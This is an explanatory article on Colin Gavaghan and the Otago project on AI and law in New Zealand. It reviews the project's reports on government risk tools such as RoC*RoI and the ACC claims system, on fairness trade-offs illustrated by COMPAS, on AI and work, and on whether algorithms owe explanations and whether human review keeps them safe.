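# Colin Gavaghan on government use of AI and AI law in New Zealand

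## Who is Colin Gavaghan, and what did the Otago project on AI and law do?

Colin Gavaghan is a law scholar who studies how legal systems should respond to new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). He is Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol. Before that, he taught for more than a decade at the University of Otago in New Zealand, where he led the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project. In 2019, he and four colleagues on the project published a report on the algorithms that New Zealand's government agencies use when making decisions about people. They called for an independent regulator to oversee these algorithms. Nearly all of this work is joint, so most of the views in it are the group's, not Gavaghan's alone.

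Gavaghan came to AI from medical law. His staff profile, University of Bristol's *Professor Colin Gavaghan*, lists a law degree, a doctorate and a first academic job at Glasgow, then a 2007 book, *Defending the Genetic Supermarket*, on the law and ethics of genetically testing embryos. In 2009 he moved to Otago as the first holder of a chair in law and emerging technologies, funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation. CCA's *Colin Gavaghan* (2021), a profile from the Council of Canadian Academies, also lists him as the first director of the Law Foundation's Centre for Law and Policy in Emerging Technologies at Otago.

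Gavaghan continued his work on medical law alongside the new post. He served as deputy chair of the committee that advises New Zealand's health minister on assisted reproduction, and in 2015 he gave expert evidence in *Seales v Attorney-General*, in which a dying lawyer asked the High Court to let her doctor help her end her life. His old staff page, University of Otago's *Associate Professor Colin Gavaghan*, listed AI, end-of-life law and criminal law among his subjects.

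Soon after examining the state's algorithms, Gavaghan began advising it. In 2020 he joined the Digital Council, an independent group that advised the government on the country's digital future, and a year later he became the first chair of an expert panel on new technologies for the New Zealand Police. He left for Bristol in 2023 and now works in both its law school and its Digital Futures Institute. According to the University of Bristol's *BDFI Academics*, he studies how far existing law can cover new technologies and how to write new law that will not date quickly. His recent publications include work on AI and employment rights, AI in healthcare and legal protection for "artificial beings", and a response to the British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

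### The project and its order of work

The Otago project ran for four years with money from the New Zealand Law Foundation, which funds legal research. University of Otago (2019) reported the grant as $432,217, the "lion's share" of what the foundation distributed through its Information Law and Policy Project. The foundation itself wrote "up to $432,217" in *New Research finds Government AI use needs Guidelines and Regulator* (2019), so the figure is probably a ceiling for the whole project. Lynda Hagen, the foundation's director, said the foundation had funded the project because New Zealanders did not understand AI and its effects well.

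Gavaghan (law), Alistair Knott (computer science) and James Maclaurin (philosophy) ran the research. John Zerilli, a philosopher, and Joy Liddicoat, a lawyer, co-wrote the 2019 report with them. They covered government first and then employment.

Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues started with government, although they did not think the greater danger lay there. In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), they wrote that regulation of the AI used by Google, Facebook and other large technology companies was "urgently needed". They started with government because a small state can fairly quickly change how its own departments behave, whereas rules for multinational companies often depend on international agreements and long trade negotiations. New Zealand also had a record of adopting information technology early, including debit cards and online medical records, and might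 serve as a model for other governments.

They also argued that a country that learns to regulate either companies' or departments' models should be better placed to regulate the other, because both are built with much the same techniques. They conceded, though, that regulation in the two spheres may look quite different. The argument is only half convincing. Knowledge of how to test and explain a model carries over, but not the power to make anyone do it. A minister can order a department to open its algorithm to inspection but cannot order Google to do so.

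### Predictive models

If parliament passed a law on "AI in government", every agency would have to work out which of its computer programs the law covered. Gavaghan and colleagues doubted that the term "AI" could settle this. They looked at a definition from New Zealand's AI Forum, an industry association, which covers "advanced digital technologies" that do what would require intelligence in a human. But it is unclear what counts as "advanced". Most people would leave out a pocket calculator or a self-opening door because these are familiar, even though most couldn't explain how either works. Gavaghan and colleagues also cite a warning from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword that the more exactly lawmakers describe a young technology, the sooner the description stops fitting it.

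The government had just avoided the problem in its 2018 stocktake, the *Algorithm Assessment Report*, by covering any "operational" algorithm that materially informs significant decisions about people. Gavaghan's group wanted something narrower and chose the predictive model, a tool built from past cases that estimates an unknown fact about a person or thing from known facts.

Their example is height and weight. Suppose an agency can easily find out how tall people are but not how much they weigh. It starts by collecting a sample of people for whom it has both figures, which is the training set. On a graph with height along the bottom and weight up the side, each person is a point, and the points form a loose, rising cloud. Linear regression, a method from the early nineteenth century, finds the straight line that runs through the cloud with the least error:

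estimated weight = *a* + *b* × height

Training the model means choosing the numbers *a* and *b*. The standard method chooses the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points. The agency can then estimate the weight of somebody whose exact height was not in the sample. Many estimates will be some way off, because weight also depends on many things that the model leaves out.

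"Predictive" is a slightly misleading word, since the unknown fact need not lie in the future. A program that infers a disease from a patient's symptoms is also a predictive model. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can estimate reconviction from an offender's record, much as a straight line can estimate weight from height. Both methods learn from known cases and then make an estimate for a new one. The category therefore runs from the mortality tables of eighteenth-century insurers to the newest machine learning. This breadth helps regulators, because an agency cannot escape scrutiny by arguing that its tool is old or is only statistics.

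Gavaghan and his colleagues also wanted a category whose members raise the same ethical questions. One can ask of any predictive model how accurate it is, whether it treats some group unfairly, whether the people it affects can get an explanation, and whether the staff who use it still think for themselves. A model that looks for fraud can go wrong by flagging an honest person (a false positive) or by missing a fraudster (a false negative). A lower threshold for flagging people catches more fraudsters but puts more innocent people under suspicion, so choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision. Statisticians compare models across all possible thresholds using a measure called the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a model that sorts perfectly and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

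The boundary is less clear than Gavaghan and his colleagues hoped. They exclude programs that plan bus routes and the simple rules inside payroll software, which seems reasonable. They also exclude ranking systems, such as one that orders patients on a waiting list for surgery, because these usually need no training and make no prediction that anyone could check. Yet they acknowledge that such rankings often matter a great deal to the people ranked, and one factor in their surgical example is the likelihood that the operation will succeed, which is a prediction. A regulator that followed the definition might inspect the model that estimates a patient's chances but have no say over the formula that sets the patient's place in the queue.

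### AI, jobs and work

The project's other report came out on 25 May 2021, under the names of the three principal investigators. Gavaghan, Knott and Maclaurin (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand*, declined to estimate how many jobs AI would destroy. They had good reason. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had found 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, and later studies by other researchers put the share of jobs affected at 14 per cent or even 5. Much of the gap came from method. Frey and Osborne counted a whole job as at risk if a machine could do part of it, whereas most jobs change shape and survive. There are still bank clerks, though they do little that a clerk of 1980 would recognise. (The authors were less careful elsewhere: they passed on a forecast that fully autonomous vehicles would arrive within five years.)

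They suggested that mass unemployment was unlikely because being out of work is so hard on people that most will take even poor and insecure jobs instead. This argument is weak because people's willingness to take such jobs doesn't mean employers will have any to offer. Where there is a legal minimum wage, workers also can't get hired by offering to work for less than that.

Their analysis of who gains from AI is better. They sketch three futures. In the "enabling" one, AI makes workers more productive and most of them move into better jobs. In "replacing onshore", AI pushes many workers into lower-value jobs, but New Zealand companies earn the profits, which the government can tax and redistribute. In "replacing offshore", workers fare just as badly and the profits go to foreign companies with more data and capital. They expected some mixture of the three but could not say which, so they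 advised the government to prepare for all of them.

The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021) presented a shorter working week as its most promising recommendation. It argued that office staff can often do the same work in four days, but that nurses and bus drivers cannot, so the state would have to subsidise their shorter hours, much as Germany's *Kurzarbeit* scheme tops up wages when firms cut hours in a downturn. The report preferred this to a universal basic income, which it supported in principle but considered too expensive.

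The evidence for it was thin. They cite a New Zealand financial firm that lost no productivity on a four-day week and a Microsoft trial in Japan that reported a 40 per cent gain. Each trial covered a single company and provides little evidence about workplaces such as hospital wards. They also note that people in richer countries tend to work fewer hours, and rightly add that this does not show that working less makes a country richer.

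Because of the offshore scenario and doubt about forecasts, the authors also proposed that New Zealand build up its sovereign wealth fund to own a share of the foreign companies that profit from AI, and that it educate young people broadly instead of training large numbers of programmers. On the second point, they noted, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released, that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 could already turn a plain description into rough working code.

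The half of the report on employment law is stronger. It distinguishes AI that does a job from AI used to hire, schedule and monitor workers, and it covers employment from the job advertisement onwards. Gavaghan said in a University of Otago release that good design could help workers and employers alike, "but there are also plenty of ways things could go badly".

New Zealand's Human Rights Act forbids discriminatory job advertisements, but an advertisement with blameless wording can still be shown mainly to men. In a 2015 American experiment that Gavaghan and his colleagues describe, Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards executive jobs paying over $200,000 1,852 times to male profiles and 318 times to female ones. A woman who doesn't know the advertisement exists cannot complain about it. Gavaghan and his colleagues think the Act probably covers such targeting, though no New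 Zealand court had ruled on it. They recommend official guidance and urge the government to consider transparency rules at least as strict as those then forthcoming in the European Union. They also warn against protections that rely on an applicant's consent, since someone who needs the job has little freedom to refuse.

Existing law already gives employees some protection when they are dismissed. In *Gilbert v Transfield Services* (2013), the Employment Court found that a company had unjustifiably dismissed a man partly because of his results on a psychometric test. The company could not explain the test and had no access to the scores. No algorithm was involved, but an employer relying on an opaque one would probably fare no better. The report's recommendation that employers "should consider" making their task-allocation software explainable is therefore oddly mild.

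### *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*

The project also produced a book for general readers, *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (Zerilli, Danaher and colleagues, 2021), which set out to explain without hype how AI might affect people as customers, tenants, patients, prison inmates and voters. The 2019 report's five authors wrote it with John Danaher, a legal scholar, and Merel Noorman, who studies technology and society. MIT Press published the hardback in February 2021 and scheduled a paperback for November 2025. The book overlaps with the project's reports, and the jobs report refers readers to its chapters on fairness and on employment. Reimer (2021), reviewing it for the London School of Economics, described it as an overview of the moral, political, legal and economic questions and praised its clarity.

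Gavaghan had a supporting role in the book by Zerilli and colleagues. Its catalogue entry reads "John Zerilli, with" the six others, and the publisher's listing also names Zerilli as the author and Gavaghan as a contributor.

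## What did the 2019 report find about the risk tools New Zealand agencies use?

Gavaghan and colleagues found that people outside the agencies could not easily check how accurate the government's risk tools were. They also found that a checklist filled in by hand can do as much harm as a machine-learning system, and that a tool that leaves out ethnicity can still affect ethnic groups differently. They took their overview from Stats NZ's *Algorithm Assessment Report* (2018), the government's stocktake of its own algorithms.

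Two ministers announced the stocktake in May 2018, a month after the *New Zealand Herald* reported critics' claims that Immigration New Zealand's data profiling was illegal. The stocktake's purpose, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018), was "transparency and fairness" in decisions that affect citizens. Officials sent 14 agencies the same questions and published the answers that October. In a February 2019 *New Zealand Law Journal* article, *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues put the total at 32 algorithms.

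The stocktake left out simple "business rules", such as a program that works out weekly pay, and algorithms that agencies use only for research and policy. It also depended on what the agencies chose to report. Gavaghan and colleagues named a tool missing from the list, the Automated Sexual Recidivism Scale, which Corrections uses to estimate the risk of sexual reoffending. (On the next page they count it among the tools listed.)

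They reasonably called the stocktake "fairly upbeat". In its summary, Stats NZ wrote that every algorithm it considered belonged to policies that "deliver clear public benefit", but the body describes the same policies only as "intended to deliver some level of public benefit". CIO, a trade publication, asked whether the authors had ended up playing down the risks. But the stocktake also reported that only a minority of agencies described a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations, and that few regularly reviewed their existing algorithms.

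Its account of Immigration New Zealand is typical. The agency handled more than 800,000 visa applications a year and used software to give them risk ratings, which determined how thoroughly immigration officers checked each one. The officers still made the decisions. Stats NZ reported that processing was faster and more consistent, but gave no figure for how often the ratings were wrong. It also did not mention the complaint about profiling, though the critics may have meant a different tool.

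The day after the launch, the Otago project's researchers called the stocktake an excellent initiative (University of Otago, 2018). Four months later, Liddicoat and colleagues still welcomed it but saw a "mixed picture". They pointed out that it "barely refers to law at all" and that it proposed no new legal protections. They also doubted that policy algorithms were harmless enough to leave out, since a model that shapes a policy can affect a whole group without deciding any individual case.

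The 2019 report also raised concerns about tools that everyone assumes someone else has tested. Courts in Washington, D.C., had used a risk assessment for young offenders for 14 years before defence lawyers examined the evidence for it. The lawyers found two studies, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis, and neither showed that the system worked.

The 2019 report covers a few New Zealand tools in more detail, and Corrections published more about one of them in 2021. The agencies may have changed or replaced any of these tools since then.

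### RoC*RoI

The Department of Corrections, which runs New Zealand's prisons and probation service, developed RoC*RoI with the University of Canterbury in the 1990s and brought it into general use in 2001. The tool estimates the chance that an offender will go or return to prison within five years. Its name stands for the risk of conviction multiplied by the risk of imprisonment. Someone with an 80 per cent chance of a new conviction, and a 50 per cent chance of prison if convicted, would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

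The estimates come from logistic regression, a relative of the straight-line method that predicts weight from height. A straight line can run below 0 or above 1, which makes no sense for a probability. Logistic regression therefore feeds a weighted sum through a curve that always stays between the two:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the offender, and each *b* is a weight learnt from past cases. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. RoC*RoI uses 30 to 35 of these facts, nearly all from the criminal record. They include the offender's age at first offence, the number and seriousness of the convictions, and the time between the two most recent sentences. The offender can't change any of these, except by committing no more crimes. This makes the score hard to manipulate, but somebody who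 has reformed must wait for the record to show it.

Corrections treats a score below 0.3 as low risk and one of 0.7 or more as high. The score helps staff decide how closely to supervise someone on a community sentence, who can join a rehabilitation programme and how secure a prison unit someone needs. It also goes to the Parole Board. It is less clear whether sentencing judges see it. According to a 2009 Corrections document cited by Gavaghan and colleagues, pre-sentence reports to judges had included the scores. But Johnston, then the department's head of research, wrote in *Assessing risk of re-offending* in 2021 that sentencing judges do not receive them. The practice may have changed. In a 2007 court case, the score was part of the evidence for keeping a man under supervision after his release.

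Stats NZ cited research in which even simple checklists predicted reoffending better than experienced staff did, which is a good argument for using a tool like this. But RoC*RoI's weights were based on people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Since then, police had begun to pursue drunk drivers more aggressively, and new community sentences introduced in 2007 had given judges more alternatives to prison. By the 2010s the tool was still accurate for released prisoners but badly wrong for many people on community sentences. It predicted that about 45 of every 100 who scored between 0.4 and 0.5 would go to prison within five years, but according to Johnston, about half that number did.

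The Department of Corrections' earlier *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* compared scores with outcomes for people released or sentenced in 2003/04 and reported an "almost perfect correlation". But a correlation shows only that people with higher scores go to prison more often, and it would be just as high if a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk.

Johnston thought the error was unlikely to have caused injustice. He wrote that, at worst, someone might have had to attend an unnecessary rehabilitation programme. He overlooked supervision, which he had listed among the things these scores influence. Someone whose score was twice what it should have been may have been supervised more closely during their sentence than their real risk warranted.

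Corrections recalculated the weights using the records of about 40,000 people from 2011, and outside experts checked the results. One expert finished his review in 2018, the year of the stocktake, but it remained unpublished. Stats NZ's case study of RoC*RoI relied on what the department had told Stats NZ, and it does not mention the overestimates. This strongly supports the 2019 report's demand that someone independent check the accuracy of government models and publish the results. The department found and fixed its own mistake, but in the meantime offenders had no way of knowing about it.

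### The police youth screening form

The Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool, or YORST, is a tick-box form that police introduced in 2007 to help manage young people at risk of reoffending. An officer answers questions about the young person, including ones about friends, family violence and living arrangements, and adds up the points to get a risk score. The form was not trained on data. An outside review in 2010 found that the factors it measured were reliable indicators of reoffending.

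Before the 2017 election, the National Party proposed also using the YORST to help identify "Young Serious Offenders", whom the state could send to a boot camp. The label would apply to young people who had committed a serious offence, scored highly on the YORST and offended again after time in custody. The form's question about a violent father may be sensible when deciding what help a boy needs, but it's hard to defend sending him to a boot camp partly because of the answer. Māori children are more likely to live in poor neighbourhoods and to come from families reported to child protection services, so the camps would probably have held a disproportionate number of them.

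One lesson Gavaghan and colleagues drew from this was that an agency should reassess a tool whenever it wants to use it for something new, even if the tool hasn't changed. The 2010 validation showed that the form could identify young people who were likely to reoffend, but it could not show that a boot camp was a fair or useful response.

They also concluded that regulation should sometimes depend on the harm a tool can do, whatever its technology. This conflicts with their choice to regulate predictive models, because the YORST is not one. They acknowledged the problem and warned that covering only automated tools could create a perverse incentive, since an agency could avoid the rules by going back to pen and paper.

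### ACC's claims system

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is the state insurer that covers everyone in New Zealand for accidental injuries, whoever was at fault. It handles about two million claims a year. Until 2018, its staff processed every claim at least partly by hand. In July of that year, ACC announced a system to approve simple claims, which it estimated made up around 90 per cent of the total.

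ACC built the system from 12 million claims submitted between 2010 and 2016. One logistic regression model estimates how likely ACC would be to accept a claim, and another estimates how complicated the case is. Both use facts such as the diagnosis, the claimant's age and whether the claimant is earning. ACC left out ethnicity and gender. The system can accept a claim or send it to a member of staff, but it cannot decline one.

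That rule removes the worst danger, which is that the system wrongly refuses a claim. If the system fails to recognise a deserving claimant, they wait longer for a decision but may still get the money. The system's weakness is that it learns to predict what ACC's staff would have done, so if they used to be too suspicious of some kinds of claim, it will keep sending those claims to the slow queue. The 2019 report noted considerable criticism of the system, including a lawyer's complaint that it relied on bad data.

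A tool used to offer help can do harm by missing people who need it. Gavaghan and colleagues were therefore right to disagree with Stats NZ, which found it reassuring that agencies mostly automated approvals and opportunities. Many agencies accept models with an AUC of only 0.7. If such a model scores two randomly chosen people, one who needs help and one who doesn't, it will give the higher score to the person who doesn't about three times in ten.

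The stocktake also includes a clearer example than ACC's tool. The Ministry of Social Development estimates which school leavers risk long-term unemployment and passes the top 40 per cent to organisations that offer them support. Those organisations don't call the other 60 per cent, and a teenager in that group who needed support will probably never know they were missed. One of the model's inputs is whether anyone has ever reported the child to the child protection agency. A similar fact counted against young people in the boot camp plan, but the danger there was choosing someone wrongly rather than leaving someone out.

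### Ethnicity and consultation with Māori

RoC*RoI originally included ethnicity as a variable. In 2003, after complaints, Corrections reviewed the tool and found that it could set the weight on ethnicity to zero and adjust the other weights with no loss of accuracy, because ethnicity correlated so closely with the other variables. That is rather uncomfortable, because it implies that the other variables carry much of the same information.

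Emily Keddell, a social work scholar quoted in the 2019 report, argued that "literally every other variable" in the tool would over-identify Māori as high risk. Her point depends on why Māori have longer criminal records. RNZ's *Kaupapa Māori study exposes gaps in prison data and support for Māori* puts Māori at 52.3 per cent of the prison population in November 2025, though they make up less than a fifth of New Zealanders. If past discrimination by police or courts explains part of that gap, a tool that counts convictions will reproduce the discrimination.

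The Human Rights Act covers indirect discrimination, so an agency cannot defend a tool just by showing that it leaves out a prohibited ground of discrimination. RoC*RoI openly uses two prohibited grounds, age and sex. If that put a group at a material disadvantage, the government would have to show that using them was reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Gavaghan and colleagues expected the argument to depend largely on accuracy. An agency cannot justify keeping such a variable if its tool predicts just as well without it.

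The 2019 report found little, if any, sign that agencies had consulted Māori about any of these tools. The evidence for a lack of consultation is limited, though. None of the material that agencies sent to Stats NZ mentioned the views of the people affected, but Stats NZ acknowledged that agencies might have sought those views while making the wider policy.

The evidence on RoC*RoI is firmer. In 2005 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the state has breached its 1840 treaty with Māori, called the Department of Corrections' failure to consult Māori adequately about the tool "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles", but held that the claimants had not established that the tool harmed them. The department announced that the Tribunal had "found no prejudice", which is a stronger claim than the Tribunal made. By 2021, twenty years after staff began using the score, the department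 had invited Māori academics to advise on the score's risks.

The 2019 report urged the government to consult Māori at once, before algorithms spread further. But its chapter on the dangers of algorithms rested largely on published research and talks with overseas experts, and the report acknowledged that the chapter did not represent Māori views.

### COMPAS and the conflict between kinds of fairness

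An agency that wants to test whether its tool is fair to two ethnic groups must first decide what "fair" means, and reasonable definitions can contradict each other. Gavaghan and colleagues explained this problem using COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 42 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a given score indicated the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Of those who scored seven, for example, 60 per cent of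 white and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct, and a hypothetical example shows how this is possible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in Group A and 200 in Group B. A tool flags some people in each group as high risk. In both groups, it flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

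| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool is equally good at its job in both groups, yet a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. No programming error causes this. If *r* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders caught and *p* the share of flags that prove right, then

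share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *r* / (1 − *r*) × *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *c* and *p* are the same for both groups but *r* differs, the result must also differ, unless the tool catches nobody or every flag is correct.

An agency could reduce the 40 per cent by setting a higher threshold for Group A, but two people with the same score would then be treated differently because of their group. Sam Corbett-Davies and his colleagues, whose work the 2019 report relies on, thought this highly problematic, but they also argued that authorities should look for other policies when errors fall mainly on one group.

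Hiding group membership from the tool doesn't help either. Women are less likely to commit violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex will overstate the risk that women pose. Northpointe's test also has a loophole. A bank could score loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, and a given score might still mean the same risk of default for every ethnic group. Yet the bank would be turning down reliable borrowers because of where they live.

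Gavaghan and colleagues advised each agency to choose the kind of fairness that suits its purpose. This is sensible, but it leaves the difficult choice to the agency, and one score may serve several purposes. A high RoC*RoI score can get a prisoner into a rehabilitation programme and can also count against the same prisoner at a parole hearing. A prisoner wrongly scored as high risk may therefore benefit from the programme but spend months longer in prison.

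Johnston wrote that RoC*RoI performs "very well" for Māori but gave no figures. Checking whether it has the same problem as COMPAS would require knowing how many Māori and how many others it wrongly rates as high risk. Even those numbers would count only people the police had caught and the courts had convicted. In Johnston's own example of drunk driving, more aggressive policing made a second conviction more likely for drivers who behaved no worse than before. If police watch one group more closely than another, a tool can pass both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's even though its scores reflect differences in policing rather than in behaviour.

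## Must an algorithm explain itself better than a person, and does human review make it safe?

Gavaghan and his co-authors argued in two philosophy papers that an algorithm should usually give the same kind of reasons as a person would, and that having someone check its decisions often does little good. They drew on both papers in the 2019 report. Reasons of that kind help someone who wants to know why an agency turned them down, but are less useful to the experts who have to find out whether a tool works. Their doubts about human review are better founded, although they assumed too readily that staff can tell a poor tool from a good one.

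### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that critics were demanding more openness from algorithms than anyone gets from people. (Maclaurin and Gavaghan were the other two authors.) One of their targets was a House of Lords committee. In 2018 it called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks, whose workings are too complicated for anyone to follow. The four authors also wanted people to have a right to an explanation, but they disagreed about what it should contain. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

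1. People often cannot say accurately what led them to a decision, because much of the process is unconscious.
2. Courts and agencies accept stated reasons from people anyway, and never ask how their brains produced the decision.
3. The amount of explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
4. Algorithms can supply reasons much like the ones people give.
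5. An algorithm therefore owes reasons of that kind, not a full account of its inner workings.

They allowed one exception. If AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard would probably be justified.

They based the claim about people partly on research into judges. A 2018 review found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, however hard both try to ignore it. A judge who has already decided which outcome is fair may also look for a precedent to support it. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as needing to make copies.

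This evidence only partly supports the claim. The research on media coverage shows that judges can be biased, but not how often their written reasons are wrong. The photocopier experiment tests how people respond to reasons rather than how they give them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a better test, although Peters criticizes the argument. Researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

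The four authors also considered the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They replied that a supreme court can too, and that any decision-maker with that much reach should meet a higher standard. This is a large concession, because a flaw in a program that replaces 200 benefit officers affects far more people than a flaw in any one officer's judgement. By the authors' rule, the program should be more open than any of the officers was.

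They were also unpersuaded by the objection that an official can be sacked or fined and an algorithm cannot. They said people need such threats because they have motives that can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. But the agency that buys the machine has motives, such as saving money, and so does the company that sells it.

### What a machine's reasons look like

They wanted explanations based on beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance" and distinguished from explaining behaviour by physics or by design. In their example, Mary stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A complete account of her brain cells would be vastly longer, and her friends would learn less from it.

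A computer may have no beliefs or goals, but it can still show which facts counted and how much. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk that applicants will fail to repay a loan, and refuses anyone above 20 per cent. It refuses a woman whose estimated risk is 30 per cent. A second program then changes one fact at a time in her application and runs the network again:

| Change to her application | Estimated risk |
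|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| No missed payments | 16% |
| Income $10,000 higher | 27% |
| Five more years at the same address | 29% |

The bank can now tell her that her missed payments counted heavily against her, her income slightly and her address hardly at all. It can add that she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. This explanation gives her something she can use, and it has much the same form as a judge's remarks on sentencing. She doesn't learn how the network combined the facts, but she probably doesn't want to know.

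LIME, a well-known explanation program, works in a similar way. It makes many small changes to a case, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, much like the straight line that predicts weight from height. The sum describes the network only for cases close to the original. It is also a second model with its own errors, and several critics begin their arguments with that weakness.

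### The critics

Peters denies that people and machines are equally opaque, because people tend to commit themselves to the reasons they give. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, participants who chose again kept picking the face they had defended instead of the one they had originally preferred. A manager who rejects one applicant for lack of experience can also expect criticism if she then hires someone with less. A reason that was false when she gave it may therefore become true of her later decisions, whereas an explanation program does not influence the model it describes in this way.

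This is a real difference, but it does little for someone who has already had a decision go against them. A prisoner refused parole wants to know why, and the board's consistency in later cases won't make its account of his case true. A rejected applicant also seldom sees anyone else's file, so most inconsistency would go unnoticed. That weakens Peters's other argument, that stated reasons must be fairly reliable because people so rarely accuse each other of inconsistency.

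Another of Peters's examples is a stronger objection. Suppose a model predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity is correlated with age in the records. The explanation program might identify age as the deciding factor. That explanation would often predict the model's output correctly, but it would conceal the discrimination that a court would most want to find. A prejudiced official can also give a false reason, but nobody can rerun the official's decision with one fact changed. An agency can do this with a model thousands of times, and it would be odd not to check just because people can't be checked in the same way.

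In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that this settles whether it should have to explain itself better than they do. He argues that the hidden part of human judgement is familiar, much the same from person to person and fairly safe, while the hidden part of AI varies from system to system and changes quickly. Some of his examples are extreme, such as an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Others are closer to government work, such as an opaque system that might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

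Hill is right that two decision-makers can give equally good reasons and still pose different risks, but how much this matters depends on the tool. RoC*RoI applies one formula to every offender, and its weights stayed the same for years, so it is surely more uniform than the private hunches of several hundred probation officers. His argument is much stronger against a new neural network that its supplier retrains every few months.

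Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations, such as technical malfunctions. If a self-driving car swerves because of a faulty component, engineers need to know how its design failed, and it doesn't help to hear that the car "believed" there was something in the road. This is convincing, but it may not require a double standard. If a pilot collapses at the controls, investigators look at medical records rather than asking for the pilot's reasons. In both cases, the right explanation depends on who needs it and what they will do with it.

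Another way to remove a double standard is to raise the standard for people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) bases the demand for transparency on the threat that opaque decisions pose to people's control over their own lives. That threat exists whether a person or an algorithm decides. If officials' reasons are as unreliable as the four authors believed, that is a good argument for auditing officials too.

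### Should the public be able to inspect the algorithm?

In the 2019 report, Gavaghan and colleagues repeated the double-standard argument but also made a demand that seems to conflict with it. They wanted government algorithms to be "publicly inspectable" whether or not ordinary explanations were also available, although nobody demands comparable access to an official's mind. Agencies were to build their own tools or buy them on terms that let outsiders see the details.

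The two positions are compatible if they serve different people. The woman refused a loan needs reasons, while a statistician checking whether the bank's model is accurate needs the model itself and the data behind it. Zerilli and colleagues allowed for both needs by separating explanation from auditing. They thought sensitive decisions, such as parole, needed regular independent reviews of performance, whether a person or an algorithm made them. For a web search, certifying the system once might be enough.

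Still, their paper supports independent checks better than it supports publication. To justify publication, the authors needed to add that outsiders may find faults an official reviewer misses, and that a model, unlike a mind, can be copied and tested. These are good reasons, but they justify treating algorithms differently from people. Most readers would also learn nothing from a neural network's millions of weights, so an agency could meet the demand for publication by releasing only those, without helping anybody understand a decision.

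### Why people stop checking

In its 2018 stocktake of government algorithms, Stats NZ thought it reasonable to expect that "a real person" had exercised judgement over any final decision that significantly affected someone's life. Gavaghan and colleagues warned that such guarantees could become "regulatory placebos", which reassure the public without making decisions any better. This could happen because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which Gavaghan and other researchers call the control problem. Gavaghan and his co-authors on the double-standard paper wrote a second paper about this problem, published in 2019.

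They distinguished automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency means no longer monitoring a system because it is usually right, as when a caseworker approves every recommendation without opening the file. Automation bias means trusting the system over other evidence, including one's own observations, so a caseworker might read the file, see that the recommendation looks wrong and follow it anyway.

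Much of the evidence comes from transport. Autopilots have turned pilots into supervisors for much of a flight. The best autopilots fail only in complicated situations that their designers did not foresee, so airlines can't train pilots for those situations. Drivers who have handed control to a car respond much more slowly to its signal to take over than they do to hazards while driving normally. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. People also lose skills they don't practise, so a supervisor who must step in during an emergency may be out of practice as well as inattentive.

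There is some evidence from offices too. Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a model that estimated the risk to children reported to a helpline. According to the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, the caseworkers were tempted to change their own estimates to match the model's.

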